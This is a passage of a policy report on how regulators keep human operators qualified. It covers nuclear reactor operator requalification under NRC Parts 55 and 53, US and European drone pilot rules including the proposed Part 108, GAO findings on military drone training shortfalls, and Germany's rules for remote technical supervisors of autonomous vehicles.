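Part 55 also lists 27 operations and faults for operators to practise. They must practise 12 of these every year, including loss of coolant, loss of electrical power and loss of feedwater. They must practise the other 15, such as a broken steam line or a failed nuclear instrument, every two years. A plant may replace this list with a programme based on its own analysis of the job, if the NRC approves.

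"Annual" operating tests can be more than a year apart. NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2025), a collection of the agency's answers to questions from plants, gives the example of a programme that runs from July 2023 to June 2025. The plant could give the first test in December 2023 and the second in June 2025, 18 months later. There would be no test in 2024, which appears to conflict with the inspection procedure, under which operators take a test at least once every calendar year. The NRC encourages plants to keep the tests about 12 months apart.

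Crews practise much more often than they take these tests. One plant told the NRC that each crew had a retraining week about every five weeks, or roughly ten a year. A robot company that copied the annual test without the training between tests would leave out the more important half of the system, and the nuclear record would not support that approach.

### When an operator misses the quarterly minimum

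To keep a licence active, a power-reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. A shift counts only if the operator fills a post that requires a licence and carries responsibility for its duties. At research and other non-power reactors, the minimum is four hours a quarter.

Suppose that in April a reactor operator on 12-hour shifts joins the team planning the next refuelling. By the end of June the operator has worked four shifts in a licensed post and a fifth as an extra crew member. The fifth does not count, so the licence becomes inactive on 1 July, though it has not expired. The operator continues requalification training but may not operate the reactor alone.

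To return, the operator must complete 40 hours of shift work (just over three 12-hour shifts) under the direction of a licensed operator, in the post they will fill. The 40 hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all required shift-handover procedures. A company representative then certifies that the operator has done this and that their other qualifications are current. The operator takes no extra examination and does not need the NRC's permission, although inspectors later check a sample of these returns.

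The supervised hours mostly restore familiarity with the plant's present condition, such as which pumps are out of service. They need not include emergency practice, because the requalification programme covers that. The airline captain returning from leave had to handle a simulated engine failure, but this operator might spend all 40 hours at a plant running normally. For a fallback operator, who may have no similar training programme, supervised routine work alone would be poor preparation for returning to duty.

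Counting shifts by calendar quarter also allows long gaps. An operator could work five 12-hour shifts from 1 to 5 April and the next five from 26 to 30 September. This would meet the minimum for both quarters, despite a gap of 173 days. Airlines avoid this by counting landings over the preceding 90 days.

New operators can go even longer without working a shift. The NRC treats a licence as active when issued, because the operator has just passed the examination. In the NRC's worked example, a senior operator receives a licence on 1 January after 12 weeks without a practice shift, and first takes duty on 20 June. The operator is still active under the rule, more than eight months after last working a shift of any kind, but would lose active status on 1 July unless they completed the second quarter's minimum in the ten or so days remaining.

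### Building the training and the simulator

Operators get most of the practice that matters in training, so its design is important. Part 55 favours a "systems approach to training", which has five elements. The company analyses the job, derives learning objectives from that analysis, designs and delivers training to meet the objectives, tests whether trainees have mastered them, and revises the training based on how people perform at work.

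The first four elements resemble the airlines' Advanced Qualification Program. Inspectors pay particular attention to the fifth. They pick errors that operators have made in the real plant, preferably serious ones, and check whether the company changed its training and taught the new material. They also look at one or more cases in which the company decided no extra training was needed. Under a similar rule, a robotaxi company would have to show how it changed its assistants' training after a wrong answer about a school bus, or justify leaving the training unchanged.

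The NRC treats a plant's training programme as approved once the National Nuclear Accrediting Board has accredited it. The board is part of the industry's own system for overseeing training. The NRC still inspects the results, but people outside the agency make many of the detailed judgements about course quality.

Plants generally use what the rules call a plant-referenced simulator, which copies one plant's control room, including its consoles, and lets operators use that plant's procedures. Under section 55.46, it must respond as the plant would in normal operation, disturbances and accidents. If applicants use it to gain experience required for a licence, its model must also match the reactor's most recent fuel load, because a fresh core behaves differently.

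The company must test the simulator throughout its life and correct any differences from the real plant. For some steady readings, the industry standard allows a difference of only 2 per cent. In one case put to the NRC, engineers had predicted that a group of control rods would have an effect of 1,000 units on the nuclear reaction. The simulator gave 1,090, but the effect measured in the real reactor was 910. The simulator's figure was therefore within 10 per cent of the prediction but almost 20 per cent above the measurement. The NRC judged the simulator against the measurement and counted the difference as a fault that could teach operators the wrong response.

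If a plant discovers that its simulator's old model behaved wrongly, it may have to find out which operators trained on it and retrain them. When a plant modifies its equipment, the simulator may receive the change slightly before or after the control room does, and operators then need training in the differences.

This level of fidelity is practical partly because a reactor changes slowly and its owner has detailed records of it. A robot company may update its software and the operator's screen far more often, so a simulator could be out of date within weeks. The rule also requires a simulator to respond correctly only to the conditions it was designed for. The simulator in use at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident failed on a combination of conditions that its designers had left out.

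### How inspectors count failures

At a typical site, inspectors watch operators in the control room four times a year and watch training or tests another four times. Every two years, at least two inspectors carry out a larger review, usually with one week on site. They examine at least ten of the individual tasks and four of the simulator scenarios, watch company staff give the test, and check whether they agree with the staff's pass and fail decisions.

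After each set of tests, the NRC calculates the share of operators who failed any part of their individual tests (written, task or simulator) and the share of crews that failed in the simulator. If either figure exceeds 20 per cent, the NRC records a performance deficiency against the plant, although this is usually not a breach of the rules. A figure of 50 per cent or more can lead to a fuller inspection of the training. If the NRC loses confidence in the company's tests altogether, it can give its own.

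One failed crew exceeds the 20 per cent threshold at a plant with four crews, but not at a plant with five, where it makes exactly 20 per cent. Among 50 individual operators, ten could fail without exceeding the threshold. Those ten would still need retraining and another test, so the threshold serves to identify a weak programme, not to set an acceptable failure rate for individuals.

Under the NRC's method for its own simulator tests, an individual passes if the crew performs satisfactorily, because the NRC considers all members responsible for what the crew does. That suits a control room, where colleagues are supposed to catch each other's mistakes, but a weak member can pass because the rest of the crew is strong. The individual tasks partly make up for this. A team score would reveal little about a remote assistant who answers vehicles alone.

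Operators who fail an operating test cannot perform licensed duties until they complete remedial training and pass a retest. The retest must not exactly repeat any item from the first test, even those the operator got right. The NRC calls a retest with the same items "little more than a review". The retest must normally be as long as the original, with at least 30 questions, five tasks or two scenarios, depending on what the operator failed.

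One exception seems too generous. When an individual operator fails in a crew scenario, the company may in some circumstances retest them on one or more separate tasks. Someone who lost track of a developing accident could return after performing isolated actions correctly, although the original problem may have been attention or communication. When the NRC runs the test itself, the retest must take the same form as the part the operator failed.

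The 1994 rule includes some national results from the years of federal testing. The share of individuals who passed rose from 83 per cent to 91 per cent by fiscal year 1991. Training programmes improved too. The NRC judged 10 of the first 79 unsatisfactory (about 13 per cent), then 6 of the next 120 (5 per cent).

These figures support Illinois's view that an outside examiner gives companies a reason to improve, but they could also mean that plants had learned what the examiners wanted. The NRC changed its examination method in 1988, which makes the early and late years harder to compare. The figures are 35 years old and come from tests that the NRC gave. Inspectors still collect results from every site each year, but companies now run the tests, so a modern failure rate would not be directly comparable.

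### Whether plants train to the test

Some operators and plant staff think the examinations reward the wrong ability, and one complained to the NRC that its examination was "an exercise in exam taking skills instead of a knowledge assessment". Others objected to trick questions and argued that harder examinations discouraged competent people without making them better operators.

The NRC replied that its reviewers try to remove trickiness and irrelevant difficulty. It had made the wrong answers in multiple-choice questions more plausible so that candidates could no longer pass by eliminating obviously wrong ones. It argued that people who knew the material should pass whatever their test-taking skill. It acknowledged that pass rates had fallen slightly on licence examinations written by companies, but considered any increase in difficulty insignificant.

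The NRC's reply addresses the charge of unfairness better than the charge that plants teach to the test. Good questions can measure knowledge accurately and still have little connection with how a crew behaves in an accident. Settling the matter would require comparing test results with performance in real events, which the reply does not do. Such a comparison would be difficult because serious events are rare.

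Plants' questions to the NRC show how training to the test can happen. One plant asked about an instructor who sees a test scenario, trains the next crew and then gives that crew the same scenario. The NRC answered that this put the second crew's test in doubt and that the company should probably use a different scenario. Another plant had removed a scenario from its test because a crew did not respond as expected. The NRC said its own examiners would have kept the scenario unless it had a serious flaw, and judged whether the crew's actions were right. A surprising response may reveal a gap in the training, which dropping the scenario would hide.

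Crews take their tests in different weeks, so later crews could learn the contents from earlier ones. The main protection against this is a limit on reuse. Inspectors expect each week's test to repeat fewer than half the questions, tasks and scenario events already used in that round. Companies must also keep people who have finished an item away from those who have not. If a plant reuses more than half, inspectors can check whether average scores rise from one crew to the next. Some plant staff asked for a firm limit of 20 to 25 per cent, but the NRC preferred to judge each case on its circumstances.

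A limit just below half still leaves considerable room for leaks. It also doesn't stop operators from anticipating the test in broader ways, because they know the format and date and have usually just trained on many of the topics. The NRC encourages plants to include important subjects from outside the current training cycle, which would come closer to testing what people have retained. The airlines' First Look procedure goes further by testing selected tasks before any practice.

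### Part 53 and advanced reactors

In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a new set of rules mainly for advanced reactors. The rules took effect on 29 April, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). Section 53.780 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, covers operators who need individual licences at these plants. It keeps the systems approach and the 24-month programme, but replaces several fixed numbers with plans that each company writes and the NRC approves.

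| Requirement | Part 55 | Section 53.780 |
|---|---|---|
| Requalification tests | Written examination in each programme of at most 24 months, operating test every year | A complete examination at least every 24 months, using methods the company proposes |
| Keeping in practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | A proficiency programme that the company designs |
| Return after a lapse | 40 supervised hours | Steps laid down in the company's proficiency programme |
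| Failed test | The NRC may require more training before return, and expects removal from duty | The company must remove the operator until retraining is complete and the operator passes a retake |
| Results | The NRC collects them after each round of tests | The company must promptly send the NRC a summary for each operator |

The new rule is less strict about how often examinations take place but stricter about failure. An NRC representative must also have the opportunity to attend the examinations. Simulators must still be realistic enough for operators to learn and demonstrate the necessary skills, and the company must promptly correct any differences between the simulator and the plant or explain why they do no harm.

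There is good reason to drop the fixed shift count, because advanced reactors differ greatly and a number chosen for large conventional plants may mean little for a small one that seldom needs attention. But inspectors can verify five shifts a quarter from a roster, whereas the quality of a custom programme depends on the company's evidence about how fast its operators lose their skills. Section 53.780 requires NRC approval but sets no minimum standard for that evidence.

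Part 53 also creates a class of operator with lighter licensing. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, it applies to "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", whose designs meet the safety criteria without counting on human action to control an accident. At these plants, "generally licensed reactor operators" replace individually licensed ones. The rule itself licenses them as a class, so the NRC does not issue a licence to each person. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) also describes the class as suited to plants where core safety functions do not rely on people.

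The company has to show this through the design of the plant, and cannot qualify simply because its operators rarely have to act. Whether the same reasoning suits robots that stop safely depends partly on what their operators can do after the stop. For reactors that rely on people, Part 53 lets companies base the number of licensed operators on an analysis of the plant, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

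Section 53.780 has no separate training or test for someone who controls a reactor remotely. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, a secondary summary, lists remote operations among the approaches the NRC contemplates in Part 53. That is weak evidence of what the NRC would accept, and the summary gives no proficiency standard that a robot regulator could borrow.

Part 55 may soon change. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026) lists it among the parts affected by a planned rule on reactor licensing and operational oversight, one of many that followed a presidential order to reform the NRC. As of 1 September 2026, the NRC planned to propose the rule on 14 September and complete it by 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

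## Drone pilots: from personal certificates to company training

Drone regulators ask far less of individuals than airline or nuclear regulators do. An ordinary US drone pilot qualifies by passing a written test and stays current by taking an online course. For drones that fly beyond their operator's sight, the FAA now proposes to drop the personal certificate and make each company responsible for training its staff. These drones largely fly themselves, and one person may oversee many of them, so the job resembles a remote robot operator's more closely than an airline pilot's job does.

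### A certificate without a flying test

Part 107 of the US aviation regulations covers commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds (25 kg), normally within the pilot's sight. Applicants must be at least 16 and pass a knowledge test, according to FAA texts reproduced by Rupprecht Law. People who hold a conventional pilot's certificate and have had a recent flight review can take a course instead of the test. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as airspace, weather and regulations. Candidates have two hours and need 70 per cent to pass, according to a training presentation by the Town of Mamaroneck Fire Department (2025).

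The current rule, eCFR's *Aeronautical knowledge recency*, lets most certificate holders command a drone only if they have passed the initial test or completed recurrent training within the previous 24 calendar months. The earlier version, reproduced in LegalFix's *Aeronautical knowledge recency*, required a recurrent knowledge test, which the FAA replaced with training in 2021. Rotate Pilot's *Part 107 Renewal & Recurrent Training (2026)* describes the course as free, online, self-paced and unproctored.

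The change made renewal cheaper and probably helps more pilots keep up with new rules. It also ended the only outside check of pilots' knowledge after the first test. Without a proctor, no one can tell from a completed course who answered the questions or whether they looked up the answers.

Suppose someone passes the test on 10 March 2026 but doesn't fly. They remain current until the end of March 2028, and taking the online course that month gives them another two years. They could legally make their first flight as a commercial drone pilot in 2030. If they missed the 2028 deadline, they could take the course late and fly the same day. A reactor operator whose licence has become inactive, by contrast, must work 40 supervised hours before returning.

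Part 107 therefore tests neither flying skill nor emergency handling. The syllabus includes emergency procedures, but a candidate who knows them may not be able to carry them out. For example, when a drone flies towards its pilot, left and right on the controls are reversed from the pilot's point of view. A candidate can know this and still steer into a tree when a gust catches the drone.

A light rule is defensible for a small drone flying low and in plain view, because the pilot can usually land it quickly and any damage is limited. It is harder to defend when the drone flies beyond the pilot's sight. Companies have flown these missions under what the law firm DLA Piper (2025) calls a patchwork of waivers and exemptions, which let the FAA attach conditions to each operation.

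### European certificates and the international licence

The European Union's 2019 drone regulation also relies on written tests for lower-risk flights, but its certificates last five years. Pilots who want to fly closer to people take a second theory examination and declare that they have practised on their own. For some riskier flights that follow a standard scenario, a training body or an approved operator also assesses the pilot's practical skill.

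The International Civil Aviation Organization's remote pilot licence is meant for larger aircraft that cross borders and share airspace with conventional traffic. Its standards have applied since November 2022.

| Qualification | What the first test covers | How the holder stays qualified |
|---|---|---|
| US Part 107 certificate | Knowledge | Online training or a new knowledge test every 24 calendar months |
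| EU certificates for lower-risk flights | Knowledge, plus self-declared practice for flights closer to people | Refresher training or a new examination every five years; once the certificate has lapsed, only the examination will do |
| EU theory certificate for standard scenarios | Knowledge, with a separate assessment of practical skill | Renewal of the theory certificate every five years |
| International remote pilot licence | Knowledge and skill, with a medical assessment | The issuing country sets the recent-experience requirements and must see that holders maintain their competence |

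Europe's five-year interval between tests is long, but anyone who lets a certificate lapse there must take an examination, whereas an American in the same position can take the course instead. The international licence is the closest to an airline pilot's, although its renewal terms depend on the issuing country. Neither Europe's five-year interval nor America's two-year interval is evidence of how quickly drone pilots forget, since both apply equally to pilots who fly every day and those who never fly.

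For many other operations in its riskier category, Europe already relies on the company to train its crew. The company submits a risk assessment that includes its training plans, and the national authority decides whether to authorise the flights. The United States is now proposing to rely on companies even more.

### What Part 108 would change

The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) proposes a new Part 108, which would govern low-altitude flights such as parcel delivery, crop spraying and surveying. It would replace case-by-case permission with general rules. According to Commercial UAV News, it would end the Part 107 waivers that companies now use to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight.

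FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two jobs that the proposal would create. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including making sure all staff have the training and knowledge they need. Flight coordinators would oversee the flights directly and intervene if necessary to keep them safe, which makes them fallback operators. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate. Morgan writes in *FAA’s Proposed Part 108 Rule* that a company may not need a coordinator if the aircraft's design does not call for one.

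The FAA would examine companies more closely if their operations posed more risk. Companies with small fleets and lighter drones would need only a permit, which the agency could issue promptly. Those with larger, heavier or faster drones would need an operating certificate. Before granting one, the FAA would review the operation thoroughly, and the company would have to develop a training programme and a formal system for managing safety.

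Permit holders would have training duties too. In *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, a summary of the proposal, the aviation lawyer Nilsson (2025) explains that all operations staff would need up-to-date training on the regulations and the limits of their aircraft. Only people the company had qualified and authorised could direct flights. According to Morgan, who runs a drone pilot academy, everyone would repeat their training at least every 24 months. It would cover general subjects such as weather and airspace, as well as normal, abnormal and emergency procedures for the model of drone they use.

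Flight coordinators would also need at least five hours of supervised flight experience on the model and recent experience within the past 12 months. Morgan's checklist lists these separately, but a table in the same article combines them into five hours every 12 months. A coordinator who logged the five hours two years ago and has barely worked since could qualify under the checklist but not under the table. Morgan also expected new individual certifications for drone pilots, which conflicts with the FAA's account of the two jobs.

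Even on the looser reading, Part 108 would be stricter than Part 107 in one respect, because it would require the person to have operated that model of drone. But five hours of overseeing uneventful deliveries would do little to prepare a coordinator for a motor failure over a school. A company could add simulator sessions in which drones lose power or stray from their routes, though it would largely decide for itself how often to hold them and what counted as a pass.

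### One coordinator and many drones

A coordinator could oversee several aircraft at once, and the FAA would judge such proposals case by case. Nilsson notes that a company could not assign a coordinator more drones than they can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions.

The emergency half of that condition is harder to meet. Suppose a coordinator oversees 20 drones, each of which needs help at random once every 50 flight hours on average, and each problem takes five minutes to resolve. In a year of 1,800 working hours, the coordinator would handle about 720 problems. During about 3 per cent of them, or roughly 22 a year, another drone would need help before the first problem was resolved. With 40 drones, the number of problems would double to about 1,440, but the number of overlaps would roughly quadruple to 90.

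Several drones can also have problems at once, because a storm or a failed data service can affect every drone in an area. A coordinator who has practised with only one failing drone at a time has not learned to decide which of two to handle first. To test this, an examiner would have to run the simulator with as many drones as the coordinator oversees at work and make several fail. A company that later doubled the number of drones per coordinator would need to test its staff again, even if it had last tested them a month earlier.

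### The rule's status in December 2026

Congress gave the FAA 16 months from publication of the proposal to issue a final rule, so the deadline is 7 December 2026. According to AVweb, the White House office that checks federal regulations received the rule on 10 July and was still reviewing it as of 3 December. A presidential order had set an earlier target of 1 February.

FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* attributes the delay partly to a government shutdown and partly to the decision to reopen public comment in January. The reopened comment period covered FAA plans for right of way and for the signals that make aircraft visible to one another, not the rules on staff.

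The contents of the final rule were not public in July, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, told a drone industry event that "what's been out in the public is very much what's coming". The proposed jobs and training duties therefore have a good chance of remaining in the final rule, though the details could change.

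### Should the company or the person qualify?

Supporters of company responsibility argue that it matches the way these drones work. AUVSI, the trade association for uncrewed vehicles, says in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that the defined roles make clear who is accountable and let companies fit training to the aircraft and the mission. A coordinator who approves routes for delivery drones has little use for some of what a crop-spraying crew must know.

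*Part 108*, from the drone training business Drone U, also favours authorising organisations instead of certifying each pilot, with credentials for particular roles. But Drone U still wants pilots or supervisors to be able to take over manually when conditions deteriorate. That weakens the case for dropping individual tests, since a person who may have to take over needs some skill at flying the drone.

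Diana Furchtgott-Roth offers a broader defence in a comment published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. She argues that the proposal has strong safety margins and mostly formalises flights that already take place under waivers. This is a fair answer to people who treat flight beyond sight as untried, but it is less helpful on training, because a safe record under individually approved waivers doesn't show that companies would train equally well with more freedom.

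The company also controls much of what determines whether a coordinator succeeds, such as the software, the screen and the number of drones per person. If the FAA held only the coordinator responsible, a company could overload its staff and then blame them. This is a reason to regulate the company as well as the coordinator, not the company alone. Airlines, for example, need approval for their training programmes, and their pilots still have to pass checks.

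Pilot Institute, an online school for drone and conventional pilots, objected to the lack of a standard test for coordinators. In comments reported by DroneXL (2025), it compared them with airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. Dispatchers must hold an FAA certificate and complete 200 hours of training at an approved facility. The school warned that companies could develop "minimal training programs that produce inadequately educated personnel". It proposed a Part 107 certificate with an additional rating for autonomous flight beyond sight.

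Pilot Institute's comparison with dispatchers is a good one, although the company would gain customers if more people needed certificates. The FAA requires dispatchers to qualify individually even though they never touch the controls. The Part 107 half of the remedy is less convincing, because that certificate requires no flying test and holders can renew it without a supervised examination. The additional rating would have to include practical emergency exercises to make much difference.

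The Air Line Pilots Association and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) also object to the lighter training requirements, among other parts of the proposal, according to Flying's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal*. A joint industry paper hosted by AOPA (2025) asks the FAA either to license supervisors and coordinators or to set a training standard that every company must meet.

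The second option would address much of the criticism without creating a new licence. The FAA could specify the emergencies that every coordinator must handle, let companies choose how to teach them, and send inspectors to watch some of the tests. Nuclear requalification works roughly like this, although nuclear operators also hold personal licences. California has also chosen company-run certification for the remote staff of driverless vehicles.

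### When military drone crews had no time to train

A company training programme is useful only if staff have time to complete it. Armed forces train their own drone pilots, but much of that training did not take place in 2014. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the problem in *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015). The report covered continuation training, the recurrent training that maintains and improves qualified pilots' skills.

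The auditors checked the records of seven Air Force units at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada that flew Predator and Reaper drones. Their pilots had to train for seven kinds of mission. In the 2014 fiscal year, an average of 35 per cent completed the training for all seven. At least 91 per cent completed the training for surveillance, but an average of only 26 per cent completed it for air interdiction, which means diverting or destroying enemy forces before they can be used.

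The Air Force let pilots count real missions towards their training if the flights included the required tasks. Pilots regularly flew only one or two of the seven kinds of mission, so they needed separate training flights or simulator sessions for the other five or six. Officials at Creech said that training took up less than 2 per cent of the hours their pilots flew.

The general in charge of Air Combat Command wrote in December 2014 that the drone units had done "virtually no continuation training" since 2007, because the Air Force was constantly increasing its flights to meet commanders' demands. The Air Force had filled only 83 per cent of the drone pilot posts it thought necessary. Skipping some of the training was a deliberate choice about priorities. One commander, who oversaw three of the seven units, had formally excused their pilots from training for four of the missions, citing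 shortages of pilots and other resources.

The Secretary of the Air Force said in January 2015 that drone pilots were flying six days in a row on average and working 13 or 14 hours a day. According to Morgan's summary, Part 108 would limit staff to 14 hours on duty and require at least 10 consecutive hours off in any 24 and one day of rest a week. A company could apparently run the Air Force's schedule within those limits. A rule requiring recurrent training would need to protect paid time for it, or a busy company could put it off until the last weeks before the deadline.

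The shortage also made itself worse. The Air Force's main drone training squadrons had 63 per cent of their planned staff, so they trained fewer new pilots, which left operational units with less time to train the pilots they had. A later GAO review found that by March 2016, pilots on temporary assignment from conventional aircraft filled 37 per cent of drone pilot posts. The Air Force told the GAO in May 2024 that it now had enough people, so the 2014 figures may no longer describe its crews.

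The Army had a similar problem for different reasons. It gave its lowest training ratings to 61 of the 65 units it reviewed that flew the smaller Shadow drone and were not deployed abroad, because they had flown fewer than 340 training hours in the year. Of 13 deployed units, 11 got the top rating and two got the second-highest. Pilots at home told the auditors that they spent much of their time on guard duty, cleaning and mowing lawns. One had completed 36 training hours in three years, half the 72 required.

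These figures measure training rather than skill, and the auditors did not test whether pilots who missed training flew worse. The seven Air Force units were also not a representative sample. The Army began its review to find out whether poor training had caused accidents in combat, but training hours alone are not enough to establish that. The figures do show that a written requirement can go unmet for years, even in an organisation with its own schools and instructors.

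The Army's senior commanders could not easily see the problem because reports on whether a unit was ready to deploy left out its drone pilots' training levels and combined the drone crews' information with that of other troops. Officials sometimes listed units as available and learned afterwards that many of the pilots had not finished their training. A regulator that checked only whether a drone company had an approved training programme could make the same mistake. To avoid it, the regulator would need records of which emergencies each coordinator had practised and when.

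## Germany's rules for remote supervisors and remote drivers, compared with France, Britain and Japan

German law makes a named person, the technical supervisor, responsible and lists the qualifications that person must have, whereas the proposed US drone rules from the FAA would leave each company to decide who is fit to oversee its drones. A 2021 act created the role for Level 4 vehicles in approved areas, and a 2022 ordinance set the entry requirements. Another ordinance, in force since 1 December 2025, covers people who drive vehicles remotely.

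The entry requirements are demanding, but the rules on staying qualified are uneven. The supervisor never has to take another test, despite carrying the most responsibility, while people who help the supervisor must pass a practical test every year. Companies must check their remote drivers "regularly".

### What the supervisor may approve or switch off

The 2021 act, which amended Germany's Road Traffic Act, defines the technical supervisor of a self-driving vehicle as the natural person (a human, not a company) who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve manoeuvres for it.

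Fischer (2025), a researcher at the German Aerospace Center, quotes the part of the act that explains when a vehicle needs a supervisor's approval. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a minimal risk condition and then propose manoeuvres to the supervisor. For example, suppose a van has broken down beside a solid white line. The shuttle behind it may not cross the line, so it stops, sends pictures and proposes passing the van on the left. The supervisor studies the pictures and decides whether to approve.

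The 2022 ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV), also lets the supervisor specify a manoeuvre that the vehicle did not propose, according to the current text on Gesetze im Internet, the government's online edition of federal law. The vehicle must then check that manoeuvre. It must not carry out any manoeuvre that would endanger other people, whoever chose it.

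This gives some protection against a wrong approval, but less than it seems to. The Waymo car in Austin sent its question because it could not reliably identify what its sensors had detected. A German vehicle that could not tell whether a bus was loading children might also fail to recognize that passing it was dangerous.

The ordinance regulates the decision to restart in more detail. Before ending a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate why the vehicle stopped and whether it needed to, and record the result. A vehicle without a steering wheel or other conventional controls can leave this condition only if the supervisor initiates it. If a stopped vehicle is endangering traffic, it must be removed first, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored data.

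If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor must take over and drive manually until the vehicle is properly repaired. The supervisor can't do this from a distant control room. At walking pace, a person may steer by remote control from no more than 6 metres away, and at higher speeds the driver must sit in the vehicle. The technical supervisor is therefore a remote assistant with the power to shut the system down, not a remote driver.

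### No duty to watch constantly

The act ties the supervisor's main duties to signals from the vehicle and does not require the supervisor to watch it all the time. The supervisor must respond when the vehicle indicates that it needs a decision or should be deactivated. The supervisor must also contact any passengers without delay once the vehicle has entered a minimal risk condition. According to an annex to the ordinance, the vehicle should need the supervisor only "in Ausnahmesituationen" (in exceptional situations).

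To get an operating area approved, the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must prove that the supervisor can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres there at all times. Section 14, which sets out the requirements for supervisors, does not limit how many vehicles one person may supervise.

Test vehicles are the exception. A company with a testing permit must show how it will ensure that its vehicles are constantly monitored, and to test autonomous functions it needs a technical supervisor on site.

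Dropping constant monitoring in regular service makes sense, given what Bainbridge reported about vigilance. But the supervisor then has to understand the situation quickly at each request, and will get little practice at this if requests are rare.

### An engineering qualification and one course

Section 14 sets four conditions for a technical supervisor. The first is a qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical, aerospace or aircraft engineering. This can be a bachelor's or master's degree, an older German engineering diploma, or the title of state-certified technician, a vocational qualification that skilled workers can earn without going to university.

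The supervisor must also have successfully completed the manufacturer's training on the vehicle they supervise. The ordinance does not set a number of hours or a pass mark for this course.

The third condition is a valid driving licence for the vehicle's class. A supervisor of a large driverless bus needs a bus licence, even if they never intend to drive one.

Finally, the supervisor must be reliable. The authority checks a certificate of good conduct and extracts from the national registers of driving licences and driver fitness. A person with more than three penalty points fails automatically. This standard is stricter than the one for ordinary drivers, who lose their licence at eight points, but it measures past conduct on the road rather than skill at the job.

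A supervisor who has completed the manufacturer's course once has met the ordinance's training condition for that vehicle. The ordinance sets no expiry date for the course and requires no refresher course, repeat test or recent experience.

The authority that approved the operating area can check at any time whether the staff still meet the conditions, and must withdraw the approval if they don't. However, neither the engineering qualification nor the course expires, so in practice a check can reveal a lost driving licence or a new criminal record but not a decline in skill.

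Two measures could close this gap without changing the ordinance. The authority may attach conditions to its approval of an operating area, and these could include refresher training. The manufacturer must define in the vehicle's operating manual the competences that each task requires, and could include recent practice among them. However, the requirement would then vary by district or manufacturer.

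The ordinance is much more exact about the vehicle. The keeper must have it inspected every day before service, carry out an overall test every 90 days, and present it for the official roadworthiness inspection every six months. These checks are evidently repeated because a vehicle that passed its first examination may not stay fit for service, but the ordinance does not apply the same reasoning to the engineer.

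### Helpers take a test every year

The supervisor may have other people carry out the duties if the keeper consents. They don't need an engineering qualification, but they must have at least three years of professional experience in transport or the motor trade. They may approve manoeuvres or drive the vehicle manually if they hold a licence for its class.

The manufacturer must train them at least once a year in handling the vehicle and any important changes to it or its software. Each course ends with a practical test in which they deal with simulated breakdowns, and the supervisor keeps a record of who has passed.

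This requirement is good by the standards of the systems described so far, because it sets a maximum interval, covers the particular vehicle and includes faults that rarely occur in service. Its main weakness is that the manufacturer both trains and tests the helpers, and loses a customer's goodwill if many fail. The ordinance also doesn't specify which breakdowns to test, so two manufacturers could set tests of very different difficulty.

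The yearly test seems to apply only to helpers. The German text refers loosely to "the natural persons deployed", which could include the technical supervisor, but the same paragraph requires the supervisor to document these people's training. It also requires them to hold a driving licence only if they will drive or approve manoeuvres, whereas every supervisor already needs one.

A possible reason for the difference is that the government saw the engineering qualification as a substitute for regular retraining. But most approvals depend on reading a street scene correctly, which an electrical engineering degree doesn't teach, though an engineer may well understand better why a sensor has failed.

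### An engineer's year without a decision

Suppose an engineer completes the manufacturer's course on 1 March 2026 and becomes technical supervisor for a small shuttle service. The shuttles run well, and by 1 March 2027 the engineer has worked about 200 shifts without approving any manoeuvres. That afternoon, a shuttle stops behind a fallen tree and proposes driving around it on the wrong side of the road, close to a bend.

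The engineer may approve this as soon as they have investigated the reason for the stop and noted the result, which at least forces a pause. The engineering qualification is still valid, the course counts as completed, the driving licence is in order and the engineer has no penalty points. But nobody has checked during the year whether the engineer can still judge distances on the screen or knows which camera shows oncoming traffic around the bend.

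A helper who took the same course on the same day would be due for retraining and a practical test. The retraining would have to cover important changes to the vehicle or its driving system, which might include a new screen layout the manufacturer introduced in the autumn. The engineer could learn about such changes from an email.

The shuttle itself would have had four overall tests and two official inspections in the year, and a check every morning it ran.

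A supervisor in a small fleet is quite likely to go a whole year without handling an approval. Suppose a shuttle needs an approval once every 1,000 days of operation on average. Five shuttles running every day would need about 1.8 approvals a year. If four supervisors shared the shifts equally, each would average about 0.46 approvals a year and have about a 63 per cent chance of handling none. With 500 shuttles and the same four supervisors, each would handle about 46 a year, but most would probably be of the same few kinds.

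Germany does not require the engineer to make up for the lack of real cases with simulator practice, although airline captains and reactor operators must do so.

Other safeguards could still prevent an accident at the fallen tree. The vehicle should not carry out a manoeuvre it detects as dangerous, and a careful company would give its engineers refresher training anyway, partly because it is liable for the damage. The example shows the minimum the ordinance allows, not what a typical company does.

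### What industry objected to, and what changed

Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, objects to the degree requirement in section 14. It argues that a general academic degree does not adequately show that someone can work safely with a particular driving system. Bitkom says the requirement shuts out capable staff and burdens companies without a measurable gain in safety.

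The first part of this argument is persuasive, since a former bus driver or traffic controller may judge a blocked street better than a new graduate in aircraft engineering. But Bitkom somewhat overstates the barrier, because a state-certified technician needs no academic degree and helpers need no engineering qualification.

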